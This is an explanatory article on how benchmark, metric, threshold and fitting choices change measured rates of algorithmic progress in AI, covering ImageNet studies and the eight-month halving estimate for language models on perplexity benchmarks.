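# How the choice of benchmark and metric changes measured algorithmic progress: perplexity and context length

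## How algorithmic progress is measured

Algorithmic progress in artificial intelligence is improvement that comes from better methods rather than more computing power or data. Examples include a new network design, a better rule for adjusting the network during training, or a better split of a fixed budget between a larger model and more text. Researchers usually state this progress as a rate, such as how many months it takes for the computation needed for a given result to halve. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimate that this takes about eight months for language models, the text-predicting programs that underlie today's chatbots. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, reports much faster improvement in the longest inputs that language models accept, which have grown by about 30 times a year.

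Doubling every eight months is growth by a factor of 2.8 a year. The second number is ten times as large, but it is the growth rate of a different quantity. The eight-month figure also depends on several choices that are left out when it is quoted alone.

### Why "better" becomes "less compute"

For a classic problem such as sorting a list, computer scientists rate a method by how the computation it needs grows with the length of the list. Hernandez and Brown (2020) explain in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* that this does not carry over to neural networks, because they find approximate solutions and there is no clear measure of how hard their problems are. So the field mostly reports records, such as one more percentage point of accuracy on a set of images, and ignores the computation used.

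Records are hard to add up because they use different units, such as accuracy, BLEU (a score for machine translation) and Elo points (a rating for game players). Even within one unit, equal gains can mean very different things. Hernandez and Brown give the example that a rise from 94.99% to 99.99% accuracy is far more impressive than a rise from 89% to 94%. Both are gains of five percentage points, but the first cuts errors about 500-fold, while the second cuts them by slightly less than half. Records also combine the effects of better methods and bigger computers.

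Hernandez and Brown held performance constant and measured the training compute needed to reach it, which is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. If one method reaches a given accuracy with half the operations of another, it is twice as efficient, and that ratio has the same meaning for images, translation or Go. They counted operations instead of dollars because prices also reflect cheaper chips, competition between cloud providers and how fully a team uses its hardware.

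One can also measure algorithmic progress by how much performance improves at a fixed amount of compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates both this improvement and the reduction in compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Improvement at fixed compute is measured in points on some scale, which brings back the problem of units. This is probably why most published rates use the reduction in compute.

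Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains algorithmic progress with a graph of capability against training compute, on which each method gives a rising line. A better method shifts the line to the left because it needs less compute to reach each level of capability. The size of the shift is the factor by which the required compute falls, and multiplying training compute by this factor gives effective compute. For example, if a developer uses 10^24 operations with a method that needs a third as much compute as the old one, the effective compute is 3 × 10^24 operations, the amount the old method would have needed for the same result. When the shift comes from a single innovation, researchers call its size the compute-equivalent gain.

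Published rates of algorithmic progress usually include some gain from better training text, even though the definition is about methods. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their approach cannot separate improved data from improved use of data, and Epoch AI considers "algorithmic progress" a bit of a misnomer for that reason.

### From a saving to a halving time

Suppose the compute needed for a fixed result falls by a factor S over m months. The number of halvings in that time is log₂ S, so the halving time is

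h = m / log₂ S

and the yearly factor is 2^(12/h). With h = 8 months there are one and a half halvings in a year, and 2^1.5 is about 2.8.

The halving time of the compute needed is the same number as the doubling time of effective compute. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) gives the plainest case: if each year's innovations let people reach the same performance with half of last year's compute, effective compute doubles every 12 months. Both expressions are common in the literature. Modest differences in halving time become large ones after a few years:

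| Halving time | Saving after one year | Saving after five years |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 1.4 times | 6 times |
| 16 months | 1.7 times | 13 times |
| 12 months | 2 times | 32 times |
| 8 months | 2.8 times | 180 times |
| 6 months | 4 times | 1,000 times |
| 4 months | 8 times | 33,000 times |

The formula gives a rate for any two data points, whether or not progress between them was steady. A fivefold saving achieved in two months converts to more than 15,000 times a year, which is arithmetically correct but useless as a forecast. Estimates that draw on many models reduce this problem, usually by fitting a constant exponential trend to all of them, but the result then depends partly on the assumption that progress was steady. If progress came in a few jumps, the fitted rate is an average over the jumps and may not describe any actual year.

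### Tokens, loss and perplexity

To hold performance constant, a researcher needs a number for performance. For language models the oldest such number in wide use is perplexity.

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token in a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. To score a model, researchers take a text that was not in its training data, have it predict each token from the tokens before it, and record the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The loss, or cross-entropy, is the average negative natural logarithm of those probabilities. Perplexity is e raised to the loss. Lower is better for both.

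If a model gives the correct tokens in a three-token text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities are 0.693, 1.386 and 2.079. Their average, 1.386, is the loss, and the perplexity is e^1.386, or 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

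In their widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) call perplexity the standard intrinsic metric for language models, meaning that it measures a model apart from any application. Perplexity takes little compute to measure and works on any text. Researchers have recorded it for both old and new models, which makes it useful for tracking a trend over a decade. However, only a trial in the application itself can show whether a lower perplexity helps with translation or speech recognition.

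Jurafsky and Martin add two conditions. The test text must stay out of the training data, or the model will give it artificially high probabilities. It should also resemble the language people want to use the model for, so a system for chemistry lectures should be tested on chemistry lectures. Perplexity is an average per token, so scores are not directly comparable between models that split text into tokens differently.

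### Context length and context window

The tokens that come before a prediction are its context. Context length is the number of tokens a model receives at once, and it can differ between training, testing and use. For example, a tester may feed a model 1,000 tokens at a time although its developer trained it on longer passages. The context window is the largest context length that a released model accepts.

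Epoch AI converts documents to tokens using a rule of thumb of four tokens to three English words and 250 to 500 words to a page. By that rule, a context window of 100,000 tokens holds about 75,000 words, or 150 to 300 pages.

Context length is a test condition in a perplexity measurement, because a model may predict better when it has more preceding text. The context window that a developer announces is a property of the product rather than a test condition.

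### Six choices behind every rate

In an invented example, an old method needs 100 units of compute to reach a loss of 3.0 on some test text and 10,000 units to reach 2.5. Two years later, a new method needs 50 and 1,000 units. The compute needed has fallen by a factor of 2 at a loss of 3.0 and by a factor of 10 at 2.5, so measured progress depends on which loss is chosen.

| Loss to reach | Old method | New method | Saving | Halving time | Yearly factor |
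|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 100 | 50 | 2 times | 24 months | 1.4 |
| 2.5 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10 times | about 7 months | 3.2 |

Both rows use the same methods, the same text and the same two years. They differ only in the threshold, which is the performance level at which compute is compared. Depending on the threshold, a researcher could truthfully report that the compute needed halves every two years or every seven months.

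The saving depends on the loss threshold because the new method's line is steeper than the old one's as well as further to the left. On Epoch AI's graph, a single saving describes the whole shift only if the two lines are parallel. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, therefore write the compute-equivalent gain as a function f(C), where the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old method with compute C. In the example, f(100) is 2 and f(10,000) is 10. If loss falls in a straight line against the logarithm of compute, a threshold of 2.75 gives a saving of about 4.5 times and a halving time of 11 months, and above a loss of about 3.2 the old method needs less compute. The conversion to effective compute also varies, since 1,000 units spent on the new method count as 10,000, while 50 units count as only 100.

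The baseline, the older method or model against which savings are measured, can matter as much. Suppose the old method was set up carelessly, and a careful rerun reaches a loss of 3.0 with 60 units instead of 100. The saving at that threshold drops from 2 times to 1.2, and the halving time rises from two years to more than seven, even though the new method hasn't changed. It therefore matters whether the old method was trained well, and for old models there is often no way to tell without training them again.

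The measured rate also depends on the period chosen. If two more years pass without further improvement, the tenfold saving at a loss of 2.5 spreads over four years and the halving time doubles to about 14 months. A period that starts just before a breakthrough and ends just after it gives a faster rate than a long period with the same breakthrough in the middle.

Studies have many models to work with, so researchers must choose which to include. Hernandez and Brown based their trend on the model known to need the least training compute at each date. Ho and colleagues fitted theirs to every model with the necessary data, using at most three from any one paper. The first approach tracks the best available methods and the second tracks typical published ones, and the two may improve at different rates. Missing data also limits which models can be included. According to Epoch AI, each model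 needs a release date, a measure of capability and an estimate of its training compute, and developers often do not publish training compute.

Measured progress also depends on the benchmark, which is the fixed set of test data or tasks, and the metric, which is the quantity used to score the results. A loss of 2.5 on encyclopedia articles is a different achievement from a loss of 2.5 on computer code, and a new method may help more with one than with the other. Changing the metric from loss to perplexity leaves the savings in the table the same, because each loss corresponds to exactly one perplexity. Losses of 3.0 and 2.5, for example, are perplexities of about 20 and 12. Changing from loss to accuracy on exam questions can alter the savings, because two models with equal loss can differ in accuracy, so different pairs of models count as having "the same result".

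### Compute saved, or a size that grows

Researchers have a well-tested way to convert a perplexity into an amount of compute. Loss falls in a regular way as models and their training data grow, and a scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts loss from the number of adjustable values in the model and the number of training tokens. Training compute is roughly six times the product of those two numbers. A researcher can therefore fix a perplexity of, for example, 12, work out how much compute an old and a new method each need to reach it, and divide. The result is the compute saving at fixed performance, which still depends on all six choices.

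Growth in context windows does not by itself show how much training compute better algorithms have saved. If one model accepts 32,000 tokens and a later one accepts a million, the window is about 31 times as long, but the developer may have used a better method, more compute, or both. A model can also accept a long document and still answer questions about it badly. Epoch AI fits its trend in window length using only token counts and release dates, so the trend accounts for neither accuracy nor training compute. Measuring a compute saving for long inputs would require the training compute of an earlier and a later model that both reach the same accuracy on the same task at the same input length.

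## ImageNet: one image benchmark, several accuracy thresholds

Hernandez and Brown first applied their method to ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that researchers use to test image classifiers. In the standard version, a network learns from about 1.28 million photographs and must then sort new ones into 1,000 categories. In 2012, the neural network AlexNet was more accurate than any earlier system, which set off a wave of interest in neural networks. Researchers kept testing new designs on ImageNet for years, so it provides one of the longer records on a fixed benchmark.

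### Matching AlexNet with less compute

The threshold was AlexNet's top-5 accuracy of 79.1%, the share of photographs for which the right category was among the network's five best guesses. Hernandez and Brown retrained open-source versions of 15 networks with mostly standard settings and counted the passes through the training photographs each needed to match AlexNet. They calculated training compute by multiplying the number of passes by the photographs per pass and the operations per photograph. For EfficientNet, a 2019 design and the most efficient network in the comparison, they relied on figures from its developers.

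AlexNet needed 90 passes over the training set at 0.77 billion operations per image, and EfficientNet needed 4 passes at 0.39 billion. Dividing 90 × 0.77 by 4 × 0.39 gives the headline 44-fold reduction in computation. Operations per image fell by only a factor of two, and the rest comes from needing fewer passes. A 44-fold reduction is about five and a half halvings, or one every 15.4 months over the seven years from 2012 to 2019, close to the 16 months that Hernandez and Brown report.

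The training runs affect this number. AlexNet had reached 78.8% after 62 passes, and stopping its run there would have made the saving 30-fold instead of 44-fold. Over seven years, that lengthens the halving time only to about 17 months. The learning rate, which sets how strongly a network changes at each training step, mattered more. Under the usual schedule, many networks matched AlexNet at pass 31, when the rate dropped tenfold. Hernandez and Brown smoothed the schedule for every network except AlexNet, which often raised measured efficiency by a factor of 2 to 4 but hardly changed final accuracy.

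A threshold this low also hides much of what the newer networks could do. ResNet-50, a 2015 design with a top-5 accuracy of 92.9%, needed only 2.2 times less compute than AlexNet to match AlexNet's accuracy. VGG-11, which was also more accurate than AlexNet, needed 1.4 times as much. The saving over AlexNet can't be calculated at a threshold of 92.9%, because AlexNet never reached that accuracy. Hernandez and Brown thought that the first system to show a new capability probably represents more progress than the later savings, and they suggested fitting scaling laws to estimate how much compute older methods would have needed.

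### Translation, Go and Dota

Hernandez and Brown repeated the calculation for ResNet-50's accuracy to see whether the rate depended on the threshold. They also made rough estimates for English-to-French translation, the board game Go and the video game Dota 2, mostly from existing compute figures. The last column below gives the halving times calculated from their savings and periods with the halving-time formula.

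| Performance to match | Saving | Period | Published halving time | By the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (images) | 44 times | 6 years | 16 months | 13 months |
| ResNet-50 (images) | 10 times | 4 years | 17 months | 14 months |
| Seq2Seq (translation) | 61 times | 3 years | 6 months | 6 months |
| GNMT (translation) | 9 times | 1 year | 4 months | 4 months |
| AlphaGo Zero (Go) | 8 times | 1 year | 4 months | 4 months |
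| OpenAI Five (Dota 2) | 5 times | 2 months | 25 days | 26 days |

The figures for translation and the games are consistent, but the two for images are slightly off. The paper gives the AlexNet period as seven years elsewhere, which explains the AlexNet discrepancy. The ResNet-50 figure would need a period of more than four and a half years. With either set of periods, the two image thresholds give nearly the same rate, which surprised Hernandez and Brown because they had worried that the rate would depend heavily on the performance level.

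Two thresholds are a limited test, and measured progress varies much more between tasks than between these thresholds. Translation improved more than twice as fast as image classification. Go and Dota look faster still, but in each case a single research group improved its own system within a year or less, and Hernandez and Brown warn that such rates belong to a different regime. Part of the reduction in Dota training compute may have little to do with algorithms, because the game's makers adjusted its balance about every two weeks during the original ten months of training, so the first system had to learn a changing game.

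### More thresholds: reinforcement learning

*Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (Dorner, 2021) tried many more thresholds. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by acting in a game or simulated world and adjusting to the rewards. Dorner counted samples, meaning steps of experience, instead of arithmetic operations, and read from published training curves how many samples each method needed to reach a given score. The two counts can show different amounts of progress, because a method can reach the same score with fewer samples by using more compute on each one.

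Sample efficiency doubled every 10 to 18 months on Atari video games, every 5 to 24 months on simulated robot tasks where the program receives exact positions and speeds, and every 4 to 9 months on simulated robot tasks where it receives only camera images. Within a single task, the doubling time varied greatly with the score used as the threshold. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, it was 24 months at a score of 1,000 and 8 months at a score of 3,000. The higher score gave a shorter doubling time in all five robot tasks with exact positions.

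On Atari, by contrast, efficiency improved more slowly at the harder threshold. It doubled every 11 months at the level of DQN, the 2015 program that Dorner used as the earliest baseline, but every 18 months at the level of C51, a stronger program from 2017.

The C51 figure is also very sensitive to the fitting method. A line through the best result known at each publication date gives 18 months. A line through only the record-breaking results gives 1.2 months, and a fit that counts every month up to August 2020, including the long stretch without a new record, gives 42.6 months. All three fits use the same task, threshold and training curves. The record changed only once in three years, so the estimate depends almost entirely on how the fit treats the months without a new record.

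### Five accuracy levels on ImageNet

In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu returned to ImageNet and gave a halving time for each of five accuracy thresholds. They used top-1 accuracy, which counts only the network's first guess. AlexNet scores about 63% on this metric. The yearly factors follow from the halving times.

| Top-1 accuracy to reach | Halving time | Yearly factor |
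|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.72 months | 2.9 |
| 70% | 7.46 months | 3.0 |
| 80% | 6.71 months | 3.5 |
| 84% | 5.35 months | 4.7 |
| 88% | 0.67 months | about 250,000 |

The fastest rate is more than eleven times the slowest. Most of that gap comes from the last row, since the halving time shortens by less than a third between 60% and 84%. In Erdil and Besiroglu's explanation, an early network could reach an easy threshold with somewhat more compute, so better methods seem to add little. But it might need an almost unlimited amount of compute to match the accuracy of the best recent networks, so better methods seem to account for nearly all the progress at a hard threshold.

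Another weakness of directly comparing real models at a hard threshold is that few models have reached it, all of them recently. The first to reach it may have used far more compute than the threshold requires, so the measured reduction in compute can be large over just a few months.

For language models, the measured rate of progress can depend heavily on the chosen threshold. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (December 2025) applies the threshold method to models from 2023 to 2025, scored on an index of ten benchmarks. At an index score of 45, the compute needed fell by a factor of about 30,000 per year, based on a line through six models released within seven months. At a score of 50, it fell by a factor of 2.1 per year, based on two models released five weeks apart. The median across all score levels was a factor of 16 per year, and a weighted average that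 gave no weight to scores of 50 and above was about 60.

One critic blamed two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers were widely thought to have used a great deal of compute to make up for weaker methods. Dropping both lowered the average only to 44 and left the median at 16, so the critic withdrew that point. He still took the spread between levels as a sign that the method is unreliable, which seems right.

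### One statistical model for all thresholds

Instead of picking a threshold, Erdil and Besiroglu fitted a single formula to published results from roughly a hundred networks. Ho and colleagues later took the same approach to language. The formula for images is

accuracy = σ(C) × σ(D)

C = α₀ + α_year × (year − 2012) + α_compute × ln(compute)

D = β₀ + β_year × (year − 2012) + β_data × ln(photographs)

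The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Compute and the number of training images are expressed as multiples of AlexNet's. C is the effective compute budget and D is the effective data budget, and better methods can increase both over time. Because accuracy is a product, a network with a small D gains little from a larger C, and vice versa.

An older method has the same C as a newer one when its extra compute makes up for the years between them. The compute needed therefore halves every ln 2 × α_compute / α_year years. With the fitted values of 0.154 for α_compute and 0.159 for α_year, the halving time is about 8 months. Erdil and Besiroglu also refitted the formula to many resampled versions of their data and report an average halving time of 8.95 months, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.55 to 25.40 months. Over that interval, the compute needed falls by a factor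 of 1.4 to 10 per year.

Better methods mainly helped developers who were limited by compute rather than data. Effective compute roughly doubled or more each year, while effective data grew by about 38% a year, with an interval from −47% to +134% that includes zero. The share of progress due to algorithms also varied with the networks compared. It was 71% between AlexNet and ResNeXt-101, a 2016 network, but only 25% between ResNeXt-101 and BiT-L, a later network whose developers used much more data and compute.

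Nine months is much shorter than Hernandez and Brown's 16 months. Erdil and Besiroglu attribute the difference partly to the low AlexNet threshold, but they also estimate 7.7 months at 60%, slightly below AlexNet's level, which is evidence against that explanation. They also note that an old network benefits from modern software libraries when it is rerun, which shrinks the measured gain.

The choice of networks probably matters too. Erdil and Besiroglu excluded reruns, which the earlier study relies on, and networks found by automated design search, which would rule out EfficientNet. The disagreement may also be partly due to chance. Epoch AI's summary of the paper, *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, notes that 16 months lies inside the interval of 4 to 25 months.

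### The threshold inside the model

*Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) describes the fitted formula as, in effect, averaging over thresholds. But averaging can't fully explain the 8.95-month figure, because an average would fall among the five halving times in the threshold table, and 8.95 months is longer than all of them.

Putting the published coefficients back into the formula, with the standard 1.28 million photographs and the period from 2012 to 2022, gives halving times of 7.7 months at 60% accuracy, 7.4 at 70%, 6.7 at 80% and 5.2 at 84%. These match the published figures almost exactly, so the threshold table very likely contains predictions from the fitted formula, not separate measurements on groups of real networks. Epoch AI similarly warns in its summary that the paper's curves of compute needed over time are model predictions and may go beyond the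 range where the model holds.

The measured saving depends on the accuracy threshold because the data term in the formula, σ(D), caps accuracy. With the standard photographs, the cap is about 86% for 2012 methods and about 88% for 2022 methods, however much compute is added. Reaching 84%, just below the 2012 cap, would take a 2012 method roughly 450 million times AlexNet's compute and a 2022 method about 55 times. No one has trained a 2012 network near that scale, so the larger saving at 84% is an extrapolation.

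If β_year were zero, the cap would stay fixed and every threshold below it would give the same 8 months. The estimate is 0.019, with an interval from −0.036 to 0.089, so all the variation between thresholds in the fitted formula depends on a coefficient that could be zero. The 88% row is even less reliable, because the rounded coefficients make that accuracy unattainable on the standard photographs before 2023.

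The headline figure of nine months is not tied to an accuracy threshold because the formula makes effective compute grow at the same rate for weak and strong networks. This approach uses the data well, since every network contributes to the estimate whatever its accuracy. But it assumes that the compute saving does not depend on the threshold, so the fit cannot test whether it does.

Erdil and Besiroglu also assumed a constant pace of progress because they had too few networks per year to estimate a changing one, and they warn against concluding that the pace was constant. They needed starting assumptions that pull the coefficients towards zero, because without them about 5% of the resampled fits gave unrealistic values for data.

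In the forum discussion of *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, one of its two authors said that the formula treats compute and algorithms as substitutes, which the data do not establish. More than half of the networks were trained on the same dataset, so the estimated contribution of data is highly uncertain. Epoch AI acknowledges that models of this type also assume every laboratory has equally good methods at any given date. According to one critic, the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower than such a model suggests.

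Even a perfect fit would describe progress on ImageNet alone. In the same discussion, the researcher called ImageNet a bad benchmark and said he and his colleague used it because nobody had tested the older networks on better ones. Some gains on ImageNet do not carry over to other images. For example, training a network to withstand deliberately misleading images lowers its ImageNet score, yet such networks do better after further training on more varied tasks. He advised against forecasting general AI from such point estimates. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, a forecasting tool, nevertheless starts from the ImageNet rate of 0.4 powers of ten, or about 2.5 times, a year.

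## Perplexity on Wikipedia and newspaper text: the eight-month estimate

Ho and colleagues took the method that Erdil and Besiroglu had used on ImageNet and applied it to text. They found a halving time of about eight months, close to the nine months for images. The abstracts of the March 2024 version and the version published later that year at the NeurIPS conference both give eight months, but the estimates behind that figure changed between versions.

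### 231 models and three test texts

Ho and colleagues collected more than 400 language models, released from 2012 to 2023, from about 200 papers and tested 25 models themselves. Each model had a perplexity score on at least one of three benchmarks. WikiText-103 and WikiText-2 consist of Wikipedia articles and share a test set, but WikiText-103 has a much larger training set. Penn Treebank consists of newspaper text.

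The analysis requires each model's perplexity, publication date, number of parameters (the adjustable values inside it) and number of training tokens. About 231 models had all four. Limiting each paper to three models removed about 50 of these according to the main text and about 35 according to an appendix, so the main fit used between 180 and 200 models. Ho and colleagues also excluded models that retrieve text from an external store, compressed models, and models trained on another model's outputs, because they expected these models' loss to depend on size and data in an unusual way.

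Of the models Ho and colleagues could use, 103 were transformers, the 2017 design behind today's best-known chatbots. The other 127 were mostly recurrent networks, an older design that reads text one token at a time. About 80% of the models with known training compute used between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 operations. Ho and colleagues say the largest models of 2024 used about 10^25, so their estimate comes mostly from models trained with at least a thousand times less compute.

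### Adding time to a scaling law

The formula builds on a scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain for an infinitely large model trained on infinite data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from its limited data. The exponents α and β set how fast these terms shrink as N and D grow.

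To represent algorithmic progress, Ho and colleagues made each parameter and each token count for more as the years pass. If Y is the year of publication and Y₀ is a reference year, the effective quantities are

N_eff = N × e^(α′ × (Y − Y₀))

D_eff = D × e^(β′ × (Y − Y₀))

Putting these into the scaling law gives

L = E + (A / N^α_param) × e^(−α_year × (Y − Y₀)) + (B / D^β_data) × e^(−β_year × (Y − Y₀))

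Here α_param and β_data are the scaling law's two exponents, renamed. The yearly terms α_year and β_year measure how quickly each part of the loss shrinks over time when N and D are fixed. They equal α′ × α_param and β′ × β_data, respectively.

Ho and colleagues set E to zero in the main fit because they could not estimate it well from their data. A and B have separate values for each benchmark, which allows for newspaper text being harder to predict than Wikipedia. The exponents and yearly terms are the same for all three benchmarks, so the fit gives a single rate of progress.

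Ho and colleagues compared about 90 variants of the formula by leaving out one model at a time, fitting to the rest and predicting its loss. In the March version, a variant with separate yearly terms for each benchmark predicted as well as the preferred formula. In the NeurIPS version it did slightly better, with a mean squared error of 0.042 against 0.048. They still preferred the common rate because it needs fewer coefficients and is easier to interpret. The eight-month figure therefore can't show whether methods improved faster on Wikipedia than on newspaper text.

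The time terms improve prediction modestly. In the March version, the scaling law without them had an error of 0.063 to 0.067, compared with 0.049 for the preferred formula. Size and data account for most of the differences between models.

A simpler variant replaced N and D with total compute and gave doubling times of only one to five months. Ho and colleagues rejected it because it ignores how a developer divides compute between model size and data. Under that variant, a model with one parameter and 10^24 training tokens would do as well as a model with 10^12 parameters and 10^12 tokens.

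### From coefficients to a halving time

Effective data doubles when e^((β_year / β_data) × t) reaches 2. Solving for the time t gives the doubling time of effective data, and the same step works for parameters:

T_D = (β_data / β_year) × ln 2

T_N = (α_param / α_year) × ln 2

Training compute is about 6ND. The growth rate of effective compute is therefore the sum of the growth rates of effective parameters and effective data. Since a doubling time is inversely proportional to a growth rate,

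1 / T_C = 1 / T_N + 1 / T_D

With the coefficients from the March version, these formulas give the following times:

| Quantity | Scaling exponent | Yearly term | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective data | 0.040 | 0.036 | 9.2 months |
| Effective parameters | 0.068 | 0.004 | about 12 years |
| Effective compute | | | 8.7 months |

Ho and colleagues report 8.4 months, the median over 100 resampled versions of the data. The table instead uses the rounded coefficients.

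Almost all of the measured progress is in the data term. Effective data grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year, while effective parameters grew by about 6%. The NeurIPS coefficients are similar. The yearly term for parameters is only about 0.001 in magnitude, and the data coefficients alone give a doubling time of 6.6 months. This makes it harder to separate better methods from better training text, because the gain from moving to cleaner text, or to text more like Wikipedia, would appear in the same term as the gain from a better training method.

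Neither yearly term is distinguishable from zero on its own. In the March version, the 95% interval runs from −0.058 to 0.032 for parameters and from −0.002 to 0.080 for data. Resampled fits with a high value for one term tend to have a low value for the other, so the combined doubling time is more certain than either term.

Ho and colleagues also tested whether better methods had changed the exponents, so that loss falls faster as models grow. A variant in which progress came only from changing exponents predicted about as badly as a formula with no progress. In a variant that allowed both kinds of progress, most of it came from the yearly terms. This supports using a single saving for all sizes within their data, but most of those models were small.

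### Turning a fall in loss into compute

According to Ho and colleagues, one year of algorithmic progress lowers perplexity by around 10%. Loss is the natural logarithm of perplexity, so the loss falls by about 0.105. For a model with a loss of 3.0, or a perplexity of about 20, that is a 3.5% reduction in loss.

To convert this to compute, suppose loss is proportional to C^(−k), where C is training compute. Lowering the loss by a fraction f without better methods then requires (1 − f)^(−1/k) times as much compute. A 3.5% fall is worth very different amounts depending on k:

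| Exponent k | Compute equivalent of a 3.5% lower loss |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.0 times |
| 0.025 | 4.2 times |

Ho and colleagues report an exponent of roughly 1/20, or 0.05, close to the 0.048 that Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020. But the coefficients Ho and colleagues fitted, 0.068 and 0.040, seem to imply only half that. They average about 0.05, so doubling both N and D lowers the loss by about as much as an exponent of 0.05 would suggest for one doubling of compute. Doubling both, however, quadruples compute, which is two doublings. When a developer divides compute so that both parts of the loss shrink at the same rate, the exponent is 1 / (1/0.068 + 1/0.040), or about 0.025.

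The smaller exponent also agrees with the published doubling time. With that exponent, doubling compute lowers the loss by about 1.7%. The yearly terms lower it by about 2.4% a year, so algorithmic progress takes 8.7 months to match one doubling of compute. With an exponent of 0.05, it would take about 17 months. Ho and colleagues made a similar comparison numerically, choosing the best split between parameters and data for each compute budget, and got 8.6 months.

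The 4.2 in the table is higher than the yearly factor of 2.7 that corresponds to 8.4 months, because a 10% fall in perplexity lowers the loss by a larger percentage for a good model than for a weak one. At a loss of 4.4, or a perplexity of about 80, the same fall in perplexity lowers the loss by only 2.4%, which is equivalent to using about 2.6 times the compute.

The conversion changes again if some of the loss, E, is irreducible. Hoffmann and colleagues found an exponent of about 0.3, much larger than 0.05, but it applies only to the loss above E. If E were 2.0, a fall from 3.0 to 2.895 would cut that part by 10.5%, which is worth about 1.4 times the compute. Ho and colleagues explain that the competing scaling laws have similar slopes between roughly 10^19 and 10^22 operations, so their data can hardly distinguish them. The curves diverge for larger models.

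With exponents this small, minor errors in loss become large errors in compute. At an exponent of 0.025, a 1% error in loss changes the implied compute by a factor of 1.5. For a model with a loss of 3.0, a 1% error in loss is only a 3% error in perplexity. The preferred formula's mean squared error of 0.049 means it typically missed a model's loss by about 0.22, which is as much as two years of algorithmic progress. The estimate can still be useful because it averages over many models, but it is a poor guide to any single model.

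### Why the interval widened from 5–14 to 2–22 months

In the March version, the headline was eight months with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. In the Ho and colleagues version at NeurIPS, it was eight months with a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months. The two intervals describe different things. The March interval comes from the preferred formula alone, while the NeurIPS interval pools the results of many formulas. A footnote in the NeurIPS version makes a like-for-like comparison possible:

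| Estimate | March 2024 | NeurIPS 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred formula, median | 8.4 months | 6.1 months |
| Preferred formula, 95% interval | 4.5 to 14.3 | 2.4 to 14.8 |
| Pooled formulas, median | 7.8 months | 7.5 months |
| Pooled formulas, 95% interval | 1.5 to 17.6 | 0.9 to 24.6 |

The headline interval is therefore wider mostly because it comes from the pooled estimate, though the pooled interval did widen too. The main text of the NeurIPS version labels the range from 1.7 to 22.5 months a 95% interval, but the abstract and an appendix label it 90%. The 90% label fits the wider 95% range in the footnote.

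Ho and colleagues attribute the changes to correcting errors after a second review of the data and to pooling formulas differently. In March they combined the ten best-predicting fits, several of which had the same structure and differed only in how strongly a penalty pulled the coefficients towards zero. For NeurIPS they used one fit per structure, which better represents uncertainty about which structure is right.

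The preferred formula's median moved more than the unchanged headline suggests. A halving time of 8.4 months means a saving of 2.7 times a year, and 6.1 months means 3.9 times. Ho and colleagues point out that the change was well within their earlier uncertainty. The robustness checks also became faster:

| Variation on the preferred formula | March 2024 | NeurIPS 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Allowing for irreducible loss | 8.8 months | 5.4 months |
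| Modelling similarity between models from one paper | 8.1 months | 4.5 months |
| Best split of compute, solved numerically | 8.6 months | 6.1 months |

These checks show that the estimate is robust to certain changes in the formula, but they don't show that it is robust to changes in the data. The medians within each version are fairly close, and most of them differ by less than the shift from one version to the other. The "eight months" in the NeurIPS abstract is closer to the pooled median of 7.5 months than to the preferred formula's 6.1. Epoch AI's own summary of the work gives the narrower March interval.

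The short ends of the intervals imply almost absurdly fast progress. A halving time of two months means the compute needed falls by a factor of 64 a year, compared with about 1.5 for 22 months. Ho and colleagues are sceptical of the very fast values and say they included them for transparency.

### Matching real models at a fixed loss

Ho and colleagues also compared real models directly at a fixed threshold. For the March version, they chose three older models and fitted a line to the compute of later models with about the same loss:

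| Model to match | Range of loss | Halving time | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM | 2.87 to 3.06 | 14.9 months | 1.7 |
| GPT-2 | 2.79 to 2.93 | 5.9 months | 4.1 |
| Gopher | 1.87 to 2.32 | 6.9 months | 3.3 |

The slowest halving time, 14.9 months, is 2.5 times the fastest, 5.9 months, and Ho and colleagues attribute this difference to the choice of reference performance. But the ranges for Megatron-LM and GPT-2 overlap, so the difficulty of the threshold can't explain the whole gap. Much of it probably comes from which few models happened to fall into each range. Ho and colleagues also mention that data on later models with known compute are limited, and for these reasons they do not rely on the direct method.

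The text beside these results in the March version describes savings of 5 to 100 times per year. That cannot be right, because even a fivefold yearly saving means a halving time of about five months, which is shorter than any of the three in the results.

The NeurIPS version lowers the halving time for matching Megatron-LM to 11.7 months, drops the comparisons with GPT-2 and Gopher, and adds a comparison with a model called ALiBi, which gives 16.6 months. Ho and colleagues compare these figures with the pooled 90% interval of 1.7 to 22.5 months, which contains both, but both are above the preferred formula's 90% interval of 3.3 to 11.3 months. Two noisy direct estimates are weak evidence against a fit to nearly 200 models, but they point towards slower progress, with the compute needed falling by factors of 2.0 and 1.7 per year.

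### What counts as training data

The number of training tokens, D, can be counted in several ways because some developers train on the same text many times, and each pass is called an epoch. Ho and colleagues used dataset size in the main fit, regardless of epochs. They also tried the total number of tokens seen (dataset size multiplied by epochs) and a version of this total that gives less credit to repeated passes. Many papers do not report epochs, so for each alternative the team either dropped the models with missing values, about 90 in the March version, or assumed one epoch.

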